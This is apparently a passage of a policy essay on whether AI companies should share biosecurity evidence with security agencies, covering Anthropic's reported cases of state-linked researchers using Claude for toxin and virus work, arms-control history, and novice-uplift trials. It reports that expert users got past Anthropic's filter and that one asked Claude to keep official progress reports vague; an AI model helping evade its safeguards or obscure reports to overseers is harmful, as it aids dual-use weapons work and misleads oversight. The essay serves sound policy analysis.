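The last two cases involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher catalogued molecules found in venom and built software to improve them, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and other medicines. The software could also have produced harmful compounds. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep some descriptions vague in official progress reports. Anthropic's filter largely did not block either project, because the company had built it to keep novices from making known weapons and these users were experts working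 on new compounds.

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. Its stated reason in the last two was that the researchers were using Claude from an unsupported region, so those two bans don't mean that the company had found a weapons project.

Press headlines made Anthropic's defences sound more effective than the company's own account did. In the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz said the company had shut down the work. Anthropic did close the accounts, but its filter had stopped all the relevant exchanges only in the first case, and that operator soon returned. Nothing in the five cases shows that the scientists gave up their research. The continuing research may matter more to a security agency than the bans.

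### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic says it withheld the names of the research institutions, the countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques, but it names the virus in the first case. It says it concealed identities because the people involved are working scientists, it does not claim they intended harm, and naming them or their laboratories could put them in danger.

Anthropic also searched more broadly, across 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", and reported finding roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had notable dual-use potential. The company did not say how many had that potential or explain how it decided which institutions were adversarial.

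The company treats the cases as evidence of significant dual-use research linked to states of concern, not of an imminent attack. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, told Volz that he did not know whether the research in the first case "was meant to be weaponised".

Anthropic also expects that as more people use AI models, providers will gain information about threats that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". This is plausible, because scientists may tell a chatbot about experiments they haven't published or described to anyone else. But a company can't know what intelligence agencies already know. An agency might have been watching the military institute for years, or it might never have heard of the project. Only the agency could say which, and it probably wouldn't do so publicly.

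The cases support sharing details in one important respect, since an agency may have information that a company lacks. Anthropic had the text of the grant application, the link to a military institute and the later research documents, yet it could not determine what the work was for. More data of the same kind might not have settled the question, but an agency with a human source at the institute, or records of the institute's other purchases, might have been able to.

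### Intelligence on foreign scientists

When a company passes such findings to a government, it becomes an intelligence source on its own users. Anthropic comes close to describing itself this way when it writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that are valuable for defence. Many of those researchers may be doing legitimate work. A researcher who asks a chatbot to improve a grant application doesn't expect a foreign intelligence service to read it. Her own government might punish her for revealing the project if it found out, and a foreign government might refuse her a visa or put her under surveillance.

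The 30-day search strengthens the objection. Anthropic started with activity linked to certain institutions, so it examined people partly because of where they worked. If it had given an agency the details of all 35 efforts, at least half of the files would have been about ordinary science. In the invented example with a hundred flagged accounts, the agency suspected two innocent people even though it made few mistakes.

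Suspicion can also grow as a finding passes from one reader to another. Andrew Weber, who once ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, reviewed Anthropic's account before publication. He told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic had made no such claim about the people involved. Weber may be right, and may know things that the company doesn't. But if an expert can describe an uncertain case as a weapons programme, a busy analyst could do the same in a classified file that the scientist will never be able to correct.

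Defenders of sharing reply that the company found these cases while enforcing its rules on which countries can use its models and what people may do with them, not by setting out to spy. They can also argue that innocent scientists may be working for a harmful programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research because their superiors had not told them the real aim, so an outsider who considered only whether each scientist meant harm would have missed the programme.

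The Biopreparat example is a good reason to look at institutions as well as individuals, but it does not justify treating everyone at an institution as a suspect. The same reasoning could make any virologist in a rival country look like an unwitting weapons developer, and no evidence of good intentions could clear her. An agency needs separate evidence about the institution, such as unusual purchases or hidden funding, before it concludes that researchers there are unwittingly developing weapons.

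A company could reduce the harm by first giving the agency only a description of the research and the name of the institution. It would reveal a person's identity only if the agency had independent grounds for concern. The agency would be less able to check names against its records, but the institution's name would often be enough to show whether the work fitted a known programme. Any mistaken suspicion would also fall on a laboratory rather than on one scientist. This approach works less well for someone acting alone, who has no institution to check.

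Anthropic kept the scientists' names out of its public account. It has not said which authorities it informed or whether it gave them the names. It says it shared intelligence "where appropriate" but does not explain how it decides. Publishing its criteria would give foreign scientists, as well as people with something to hide, a better idea of when their work might reach a government.

Scientists who fear surveillance may also switch to other products. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI said in July that its tests of leading Chinese models, which anyone can get for free, indicated that they lacked the same protections. If legitimate and suspicious users moved to such models, American companies and the agencies they inform would lose sight of them. A company that wants to remain a useful source of warnings therefore has a practical reason to report sparingly.

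### Who would read the details

Sending details to security agencies helps only if someone there can understand them. The same Washington Post article, published in August 2026, reported that OpenAI had recently given the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risks. The claim comes from one unnamed person familiar with the meetings, and the Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. The article does not name the agencies or describe how much detail they received.

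OpenAI had previously briefed the administration after its researchers concluded in the summer of 2025 that its models were close to a "high" level of biological capability, at which they could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. That July, the company invited more than 50 government experts to San Francisco to discuss how its systems could help with biological defence.

Telecom Live's *OpenAI says it has briefed White House on new AI model* relays an Axios report that OpenAI later briefed the White House and several agencies on a product, the Rosalind Biodefense Program, which gives trusted developers access to a specialised model for the life sciences. The product may well be useful for defence, but officials who hear about a danger and a remedy from the same company need enough expertise to judge each separately.

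By 2026 the White House had lost much of that expertise. At the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people there worked on biological security, according to three former officials who spoke to the Post anonymously. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned, and at times nobody in the White House worked solely on the subject. A small, changing group filled in, including an Air Force doctor, a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little experience in the field, and a junior fellow who had no security clearance and so could not read classified briefings.

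The administration also broke up parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that dealt with biological threats, and closed the National Security Council's health security unit. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the White House pandemic office under Biden, said the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He and the anonymous officials had worked on the policies that Trump was replacing, so they are not neutral witnesses. But the White House did not address the newspaper's questions about staffing, and said instead that the policies it had inherited were inadequate despite the number of people who had worked on them.

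These losses weaken the claim that security agencies will use whatever they receive. An agency could compare the imaginary company's task with its files on foreign programmes only if it still employed someone who understood both the biology and the intelligence. Otherwise, the report might go unread, or a reader with little training might treat an uncertain result as proof.

Advocates can reply that the White House mainly coordinates, while other bodies do the testing and investigating. CAISI had completed its 40 evaluations by May, and a former leader of the government's accelerated COVID-19 vaccine programme was helping the Pentagon use AI to develop new biological defences. The White House pandemic office, which had lost all its staff, returned when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. In August Politico reported a new White House initiative involving its cybersecurity office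 and a senior health official. There may also be time to rebuild. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, told the Post that the worst fears were still "a ways out".

Rebuilding takes money as well as time. The council's analysis found that federal biosecurity spending peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, and that the administration had proposed further cuts. Steph Guerra, who built up NIST's testing capacity, now works at RAND. One departure is weak evidence about the state of the whole office, but few people have both training in biology and experience testing AI.

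A company can start sharing evidence before the whole system recovers. It can ask which office has a cleared biologist who knows the relevant weapons programmes, and send the task and threat model there first. Briefing six agencies at once would increase the risk of mishandling, though it may look more responsible. If each agency had an independent 5% chance of mishandling the material, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26%.

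## The case for keeping defence and intelligence bodies at a distance

People who would keep defence and intelligence bodies at a distance worry more about what a competent agency would do with a dangerous finding than about an agency mishandling it. An agency's scientists may have to study how to make a weapon in order to defend against it, and their results would also help a government that wanted the weapon. Even if their own government never wants it, a rival country that learns of the work may assume that it does. People who hold this view would send an AI company's evidence to civilian testing institutes and health agencies, and tell security agencies as little as possible.

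### The security dilemma in biology

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one country's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind, leaving everyone worse off. In 2004 the arms-control specialist Jonathan Tucker applied the idea to American biodefence in *Biological Threat Assessment*, citing *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004).

The dilemma is severe in biology because defensive and offensive research can involve the same work. Scientists who want to know whether a vaccine would stop a modified bacterium may have to make the bacterium. A foreign government may learn that they made it but can't see why. Tucker argues that because intent is so hard to judge, states err on the side of caution and react to a rival's capabilities. They may start similar research themselves, and a programme that begins as defensive can gather momentum and turn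 offensive.

Suppose a country thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a secret weapons programme. It then discovers that the rival has been making a dangerous microbe. A weapons programme would certainly do this, and a purely defensive one would do so 30% of the time. The country should therefore raise its estimate to about 15%. Next it finds that the rival left the work out of its official declarations. If a weapons programme would always hide such work and a defensive one would hide it 30% of the time, the estimate rises to about 37%.

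If ignoring a rival's real weapons programme would do a country five times as much harm as preparing for an imaginary one, the country should start preparing once the probability that the programme is real passes one in six. The rival's research alone would not raise the country's estimate past that point, but the research and the secrecy together would, even if the rival were innocent. The figures are invented, but they show why openness about defensive work can matter as much as the work itself.

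### What the Biological Weapons Convention allows

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans biological weapons but allows research to defend against them, and Article I separates the two by purpose. Countries may not develop, produce or stockpile microbes or toxins in kinds or amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore keep a lethal bacterium to test a vaccine, but keeping it would be illegal if the government intended it for a weapon.

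This wording keeps the treaty from going out of date because it covers microbes that nobody had imagined in 1972. It does not specify how much dangerous material a country may keep or make to study a threat. Article I also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use, with no exception for protective purposes.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to look for signs that a facility has a hidden purpose, such as a production line far larger than any vaccine project needs. Governments spent six years negotiating a system of mandatory declarations and inspections, but the Bush administration rejected the draft in August 2001. According to Tucker, it did so partly because it feared that visits to American biodefence facilities would expose classified threat assessments. Secrecy around defensive research therefore helped defeat a system that might have reassured other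 countries about that research.

Governments still make annual declarations about their biodefence work under measures that members of the Biological Weapons Convention introduced in 1986 and 1991 to build confidence. The reliability of each declaration depends on the government that writes it.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly broke it. In 1974 it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories. *Nuclear blindness*, a history of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, says its main purpose was to hide weapons work behind nominally civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises. By Anthropic's account, most of its researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive research. According to NDU Press (2016), the Politburo, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the military's General Staff made the high-level decisions on biological weapons.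 Even managers lacked the clearance to learn about those decisions.

Foreign governments found it just as hard to establish the truth about a 1979 accident at a military facility in Sverdlovsk, which released deadly bacteria. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin finally admitted the accident thirteen years later.

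In May 1990 the United States and Britain formally complained that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, helped to write the denial, and one of its officials, Ken Alibek, took it to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov replied, "I know that none of what is written here is true," according to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland.

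Biopreparat shows how thoroughly a state can disguise the purpose of its research. Its leaders wanted weapons from the start, so it doesn't show that defensive programmes drift into offence. It also gives advocates of sharing an argument, since Washington and London could hardly have complained about the programme without intelligence on it. If intelligence agencies stopped learning about biology, they would be less likely to detect a similar programme in future.

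### The American projects disclosed in 2001

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. A 1975 White House memorandum set out what defensive research the Biological Weapons Convention allowed. Tucker notes that the memorandum permitted studies of the country's vulnerabilities but did not authorise creating new pathogens or weapon techniques to assess a threat. For two decades, officials ran the defensive programme fairly openly and described their threat assessments in unclassified annual reports to Congress.

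In the late 1990s the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began secret studies that, in Tucker's view, clearly went beyond those limits. They did not tell Congress about the change, and even the National Security Council staff did not know about all of the classified work.

The New York Times revealed three of the projects on 4 September 2001. In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain developed by Russian scientists, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. In Project Clear Vision, a CIA contractor set out to rebuild and test a small Soviet-designed biological bomb. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency set up a mock production plant to see whether someone could build a real one from commercial equipment.

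The Bush administration said all three complied with the convention because their intent was defensive. Some legal scholars disagreed about the bomb, arguing that the convention's allowance for peaceful purposes covers microbes and toxins but not delivery devices. Otherwise, they argued, a country violating the convention could collect every part of a weapon and claim it was for research.

The United States had also left the projects out of its annual declarations, after years of holding them up as a standard for others. Tucker thinks Washington would almost certainly have accused Iran of violating the treaty if Iran had secretly done the same things. He does not claim that the Americans were planning to build an arsenal, and he does not name a country that started or expanded a weapons programme in response. The episode therefore shows how defensive work arouses suspicion, but not that the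 projects set off an arms race.

### Tucker's criticism and the case for threat research

After the attacks of 2001, civilian biodefence funding rose from $414 million that year to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. The Department of Homeland Security set up a centre whose work included studying how terrorists might use genetic engineering. Tucker thought this was a mistake because the terrorists he knew of were pursuing biological weapons by crude methods and lacked the skills the centre would be preparing for. He also expected its analysts to guess badly, because people who try to predict an enemy's inventions tend to assume the enemy thinks as they do. The research could also arm an attacker, he argued, if microbes or knowledge leaked. Harris (2008) later raised the same concern after genetic analysis linked the anthrax in the 2001 letters to the Army's own biodefence centre.

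*United States biodefense international law and the problem of intent* also concludes that threat-assessment projects make biological attacks more likely because they weaken the international norm against deliberately causing disease.

Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, defend this kind of work as "a critical component of national biodefense". They write that threat assessments should ideally give policymakers clear guidance on which research and countermeasures to put first. A government that refuses to study threats still has to decide which vaccines to buy, but with less evidence. The Bush administration also argued that studying threats early would shorten the time between discovering a new weapon and having a treatment.

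Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the Homeland Security department's threat-analysis programme, promised that the new centre would not make microbes more harmful just to see what was possible. He said it might study such a microbe if validated information suggested that someone else had already made one. Tucker replied that other countries could still see the work as a cover for offensive research, because defensive and offensive research differ largely in intent.

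*U.S. threat assessment process and oversight of biological research at NBACC* (2019), which examines the same centre, gives two reasons why the research remains controversial. The public knows too little about how officials choose and carry out the work, and estimates of the harm it could do vary widely. More openness would help with the first problem and might also narrow the range of estimates.

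Tucker accepted a role for security agencies in biology, but he wanted the United States to declare every biodefence project, including classified ones, while withholding sensitive technical details. He also wanted it to assess threats jointly with allies and have an interagency board check that the work complied with the treaty. He proposed that the president publicly renounce making microbes more dangerous in order to study them. The government would instead fund drugs that work against many diseases and faster drug development, which no rival could mistake for weapons research.

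### The same problem with AI

A weapons programme could use a detailed threat model as a plan. The record of a capability evaluation can be just as useful to it. Testers may remove a model's safeguards or train it further on biology to bring out its most harmful performance, and their notes show how to reproduce it. The testers also come close to creating the threat they are measuring, because the altered model is more dangerous than the one on sale.

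An agency that examines a model already on sale is studying an existing threat, and rivals can examine the same product. Training the model to be better at biology is closer to the "what-if" research that Parker said his centre would avoid. That training may still be worth doing, because an attacker might do it too, but it will be harder to explain to a suspicious foreign government.

Tucker's doubts about terrorists' skills carry less weight now than in 2004, because AI might supply some of the skill they lacked. His point about guessing still applies, since the hypothetical company's experts may have built their trial around a step they would find hard themselves.

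The Biological Weapons Convention gives little guidance here because Article I covers microbes, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, but does not mention information or software. A defence ministry that only read the company's threat model would probably not break the convention. Other countries would also find this kind of analysis harder to detect than laboratory research, since a few analysts with computers can do it without a special building.

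The imaginary company could give a security agency a general warning, the headline result and the trial's statistics with little fear of helping a weapons programme. The agency could learn from these that the model may be worth trying, but not how to use it.

Most of the danger in sharing this evidence comes from the threat model, the task and the marking scheme. Details of a fault in the safeguards could help a weapons programme use the model without being refused. But a government that tests AI models may already have a version without safeguards, so those details would help it less.

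Information about suspicious users may include their research documents, as some of Anthropic's evidence did. Those documents might help a weapons programme, although information about the people themselves seems unlikely to. An agency that received a foreign scientist's plan for altering a virus might want to repeat the experiment to find out whether existing treatments would work. The Defense Intelligence Agency gave much the same reason for Project Jefferson.

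This conflicts with the strongest argument for sharing, which is that an agency can compare the company's task with what it knows about foreign programmes. As a compromise, a few biologists with security clearances from a civilian testing institute could read the agency's files on its premises and tell the company only whether the result mattered. The agency would never hold a copy of the task. However, it might refuse in order to protect its sources. The biologists' questions could also reveal which step they were worried about. In the United States, the separation would be incomplete because security agencies already take part in the civilian centre's tests.

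### Could a warning start a race?

The racing argument is that a government told of a national-security threat may decide it must have the same capability before its rivals do. It might look for military uses of the biological knowledge or speed up AI development in general.

Lewis and colleagues' example of Japan, whose programme began after other powers renounced biological weapons, supports the fear about weapons. So does a deception campaign of the late 1960s, in which the United States falsely implied that it had a clandestine biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake". They think it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme, and that this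 belief spurred the Soviet one. The campaign was a deliberate lie to people who were already suspicious, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an honest warning about a commercial product. But it does suggest that a state may develop a weapons capability because it believes a rival has one.

The evidence on AI development is more recent. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed to an AI alert system with China in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American AI companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that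 people were using in cyberattacks. Bessent treated a danger from AI as a reason to stay ahead in building it, as the racing argument predicts.

But he was talking about hacking, and both governments already had strong reasons to compete. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins" and describes China's plan to lead in science and technology. Another warning about biology would probably add little to their rivalry. Public responses to such warnings have mostly been defensive, including DNA screening and an attempt to rebuild the White House's biodefence staff. A government that responded by starting a weapons programme would keep it secret, so the public record can't rule that out.

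The main reply to the racing argument is that security agencies will learn about the danger anyway. In October 2024 the White House called for classified tests of AI and biological threats, and a foreign intelligence service can buy access to a commercial model. A company that withholds its headline result from these agencies may not delay them much, and may lose a chance to explain how uncertain the result is.

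This reply is weaker for the threat model and the task. An agency with good biologists could produce its own versions, but receiving finished ones would save it time, which is what matters in a race. The reply also weakens the case for sharing, because a company gains less by sending details that agencies would soon work out themselves. Early disclosure matters most when a release is only weeks away.

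A company can try to discourage a race by presenting its result as a product safety and public health problem, with remedies such as delaying release or improving screening. This may influence the first officials who read the result, but others can still describe it as a strategic threat as soon as they have it.

### Choosing between countries

A company that decides to inform security agencies must also decide which country's agencies to tell. An engineered disease could cross borders, so the governments the company leaves out may need the warning just as much. The best-documented recent case of unequal access concerns hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a group of mostly American companies so they could find flaws in their own systems. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reported in June that the British government was the only known recipient outside the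 United States. UK AISI had tested the model before its launch.

European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to negotiate access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed permission from the US government, and that Washington was said to oppose sharing the model with any foreign government. The two sides also had to settle how much access Anthropic would have to European systems. Permission apparently mattered inside the United States too, since Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026) reported on 27 June that the company could restore some American users' access to Mythos 5, a newer model.

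The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency had received Mythos 5 and was testing it by 10 September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the negotiations lasted five months. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) says the EU got access three months after selected partners did.

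A biological finding might be shared faster than a working model, because a report is simpler to send. But the imaginary company plans to release its model within weeks. If it had to wait even three months for permission and terms, European health officials would hear of the danger after customers had the model. Tucker's idea of assessing threats jointly with allies would avoid some of this delay, provided the governments agreed the terms before anyone had a finding to share.

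Sharing with a rival is harder. The September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), although the United States announced plans for a line the two countries could use to report AI incidents. In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

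Biological risk is at least one concern that the United States and China share. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists people using AI to help build biological weapons among the risks that worry both countries. David Edelman, who spent seven years in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, discusses shared worries about biological risk in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). It remains unclear what the new line is for. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, but did not mention an alarming test result.

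Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. None of these reports mentions a commitment to share biological findings.

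War on the Rocks classes the dialogue and the incident line as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary and have no means of verification or enforcement. Such measures can still be useful in a crisis. In 2016 President Obama used a hotline with Moscow, set up in 1963, to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. They are also easy to abandon, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. The annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are also confidence-building measures, and the United States left its three secret projects out of them.

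Governments also use safety talks to learn about each other. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials value the talks partly because they give the US insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China can presumably use them the same way, so American officials would be unwise to hand over the company's task or threat model. They could safely describe how the trial worked, how many people took part and how large the uplift was. Chinese scientists could then design their own task and test whether Chinese models have the same ability.

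## Can lawmakers judge evidence they are not allowed to see?

If legislators could make sound decisions from a short summary, a company could give them its conclusion and keep the rest private, which would resolve much of the dispute between open warning and restriction. A good way to test this is to summarise in one line a trial whose methods and results are public, and see what the summary leaves out.

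### One trial, three honest summaries

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five harmless tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who marked the results did not know which group had produced them.

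The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The team then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The low end of that interval would mean that AI made success less likely. The team had not planned this second analysis, so it deserves less weight than the first.

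A witness could honestly describe the trial to a committee in at least three ways.

| Summary | Figures behind it | What a committee might do |
|---|---|---|
| AI did not help novices finish the work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Drop a bill on AI testing |
| AI probably made a typical task about 40% more likely to succeed | Estimated ratio of 1.42, and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit | Require safeguards now |
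| The trial was too small to tell | 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds | Pay for a larger trial first |

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own account for general readers, reports no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks but a positive trend.

The third summary reflects how few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to do so. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI doubled a novice's odds of success.

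Suppose a senator initially thought there was a 50% chance that AI doubled those odds and a 50% chance that it made no difference. A trial like this would miss a doubling 64% of the time, and would find no significant effect about 95% of the time if AI made no difference. After hearing that the trial found no significant effect, she should lower her estimate of the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. If she heard just "no effect", she might lower it almost to zero. Knowing how many people took part and how many succeeded would prevent that mistake, and neither number would help an attacker.

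Ratios can mislead as well. The statistical model estimated that AI improved success on the three core tasks together by a factor of 1.32. Since 6.6% of novices finished them with the internet alone, this implies a success rate of about 9% with AI, with a plausible range from 5% to 15%. A witness could describe the same estimate as AI raising success by a third or as AI helping two more novices in every hundred.

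The final counts also leave out partial progress. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, so more of them might have finished given more than eight weeks. But the trial did not include buying materials or setting up a laboratory, so it can't show that any of these people could have made a virus on their own.

Expert opinion would have been a poor substitute for these data. In a companion survey, specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Had Congress asked them beforehand, they would have said that AI would more than double the success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the results.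 This doesn't show that the estimates became more accurate, and it may be partly because the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then.

The forecasters expected that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. A legislator who hears only the uplift figure could easily assume that the danger had grown fivefold.

### What the notebooks showed

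Although the trial's methods were public, readers disagreed about why AI had helped so little. Some thought the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain only by doing laboratory work, is important. Others thought the AI models weren't good enough yet.

In November 2026, researchers at RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, looked for an answer in the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, focuses on a task that began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made clumsy laboratory work look like the main obstacle.

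But the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people reached the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, which raised the success rate from 21% to 41%.

This matters to a legislator because the two explanations lead to different forecasts. Better chatbots may not change much if novices fail because they lack practical skill, but could help them a great deal if they fail because chatbots give them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI models often gave incorrect advice in 2025, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

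Their work is a reanalysis, so it can't show how novices would perform with the newer models. Nobody knows whether the people who chose the wrong materials would have failed later anyway. SecureBio also has a position on the question. Nine days earlier, its site published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, in which Jia, Bostock and Mak argued that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience. An outside group with no stake in that argument should repeat the count.

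Tests on a computer suggest the opposite of the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

The summary "Novices with AI beat experts" is also incomplete without the scores. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one set of questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, novices with AI scored 28% and leading experts scored 22%. Both groups therefore got most of the questions wrong. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help, which suggests that novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

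High scores on such tests can also mean less than they seem to. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the tasks no longer reveal anything new about what AI can do. It finds that recent gains came mainly on difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. A lawmaker told that a model scored 90% would need to know which kind of task it had improved on.

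One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that policymakers can interpret such trials accurately only if the methods are transparent. The co-author also warns that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, a novice learning laboratory work. It did not test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, which would be much harder to study.

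The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have followed. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing such trials as future work.

### What outsiders can check in a developer's judgement

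AI companies often give lawmakers a verdict backed by much less evidence than Hong and colleagues published. Typically, a company announces whether a model has reached a threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. When a company can no longer rule this out depends on how sure it wants to be. One that wants to be 99% sure will reach that point much sooner than one satisfied with 80%, even if both have the same test results.

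OpenAI has classified models as "High" in biological capability as a precaution, applying the stricter safeguards without having established that the models are that capable. Outsiders can read the company's definition of "High" and try to get past the safeguards, but they can't tell from the label how close a model is to the threshold. A precautionary label is also very hard to prove wrong, because the company can answer any reassuring result by saying that it was only being careful. A legislator can therefore treat the label as good evidence of the precautions OpenAI took, but only as weak evidence of what the model can do.

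In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. An outsider can compare both statements with the company's written definitions, but testing them would take expert participants and a version of the model that ordinary customers can't get. The Hong trial studied novices, so a senator couldn't use it to confirm or refute Anthropic's judgement about well-resourced attackers.

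In September, Anthropic judged that its five biological cases were not evidence of an imminent attack. Outsiders can check even less of this judgement, because only Anthropic has the full conversations. The authorities it informed may have been able to investigate further, but a legislator would have to ask them.

### The 2023 dispute over control groups

Sceptics made a similar complaint in 2023, when the evidence was much thinner. *Propaganda or Science*, an online essay, followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download. According to the essay, the paper's best evidence came from Anthropic, including Amodei's Senate testimony, and depended on data that nobody outside the company could see. The essay traced the rest to one experiment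 without a control group.

The essay proposed testing such evidence by asking whether an AI model provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere, and whether lacking that information is what stops them from making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb, for example, is getting enriched uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would achieve very little.

A control group answers the first question. If the imaginary company had not given half its biologists a search engine, it could have reported only that 60% of the people with its model completed the task. Nobody would have known that about half of those people would probably have succeeded with a search engine instead.

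Biosecurity researchers replied that they had evidence they could not safely publish, since a realistic account of how an amateur could start a pandemic might help an amateur do it. They also pointed out that governments already base laws about nuclear weapons and espionage on secret information. The essay's author answered that people who want a law because of secret evidence must be especially careful with the evidence they do show, and should invite their critics to work with them. Another sceptic recalled the claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

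The researchers' reply might justify withholding a task or a threat model, but not leaving out a control group, whose results would be harmless to publish. Some of the researchers the sceptics had criticised accepted that, without a control group, their study did not show that existing models significantly increased the risk.

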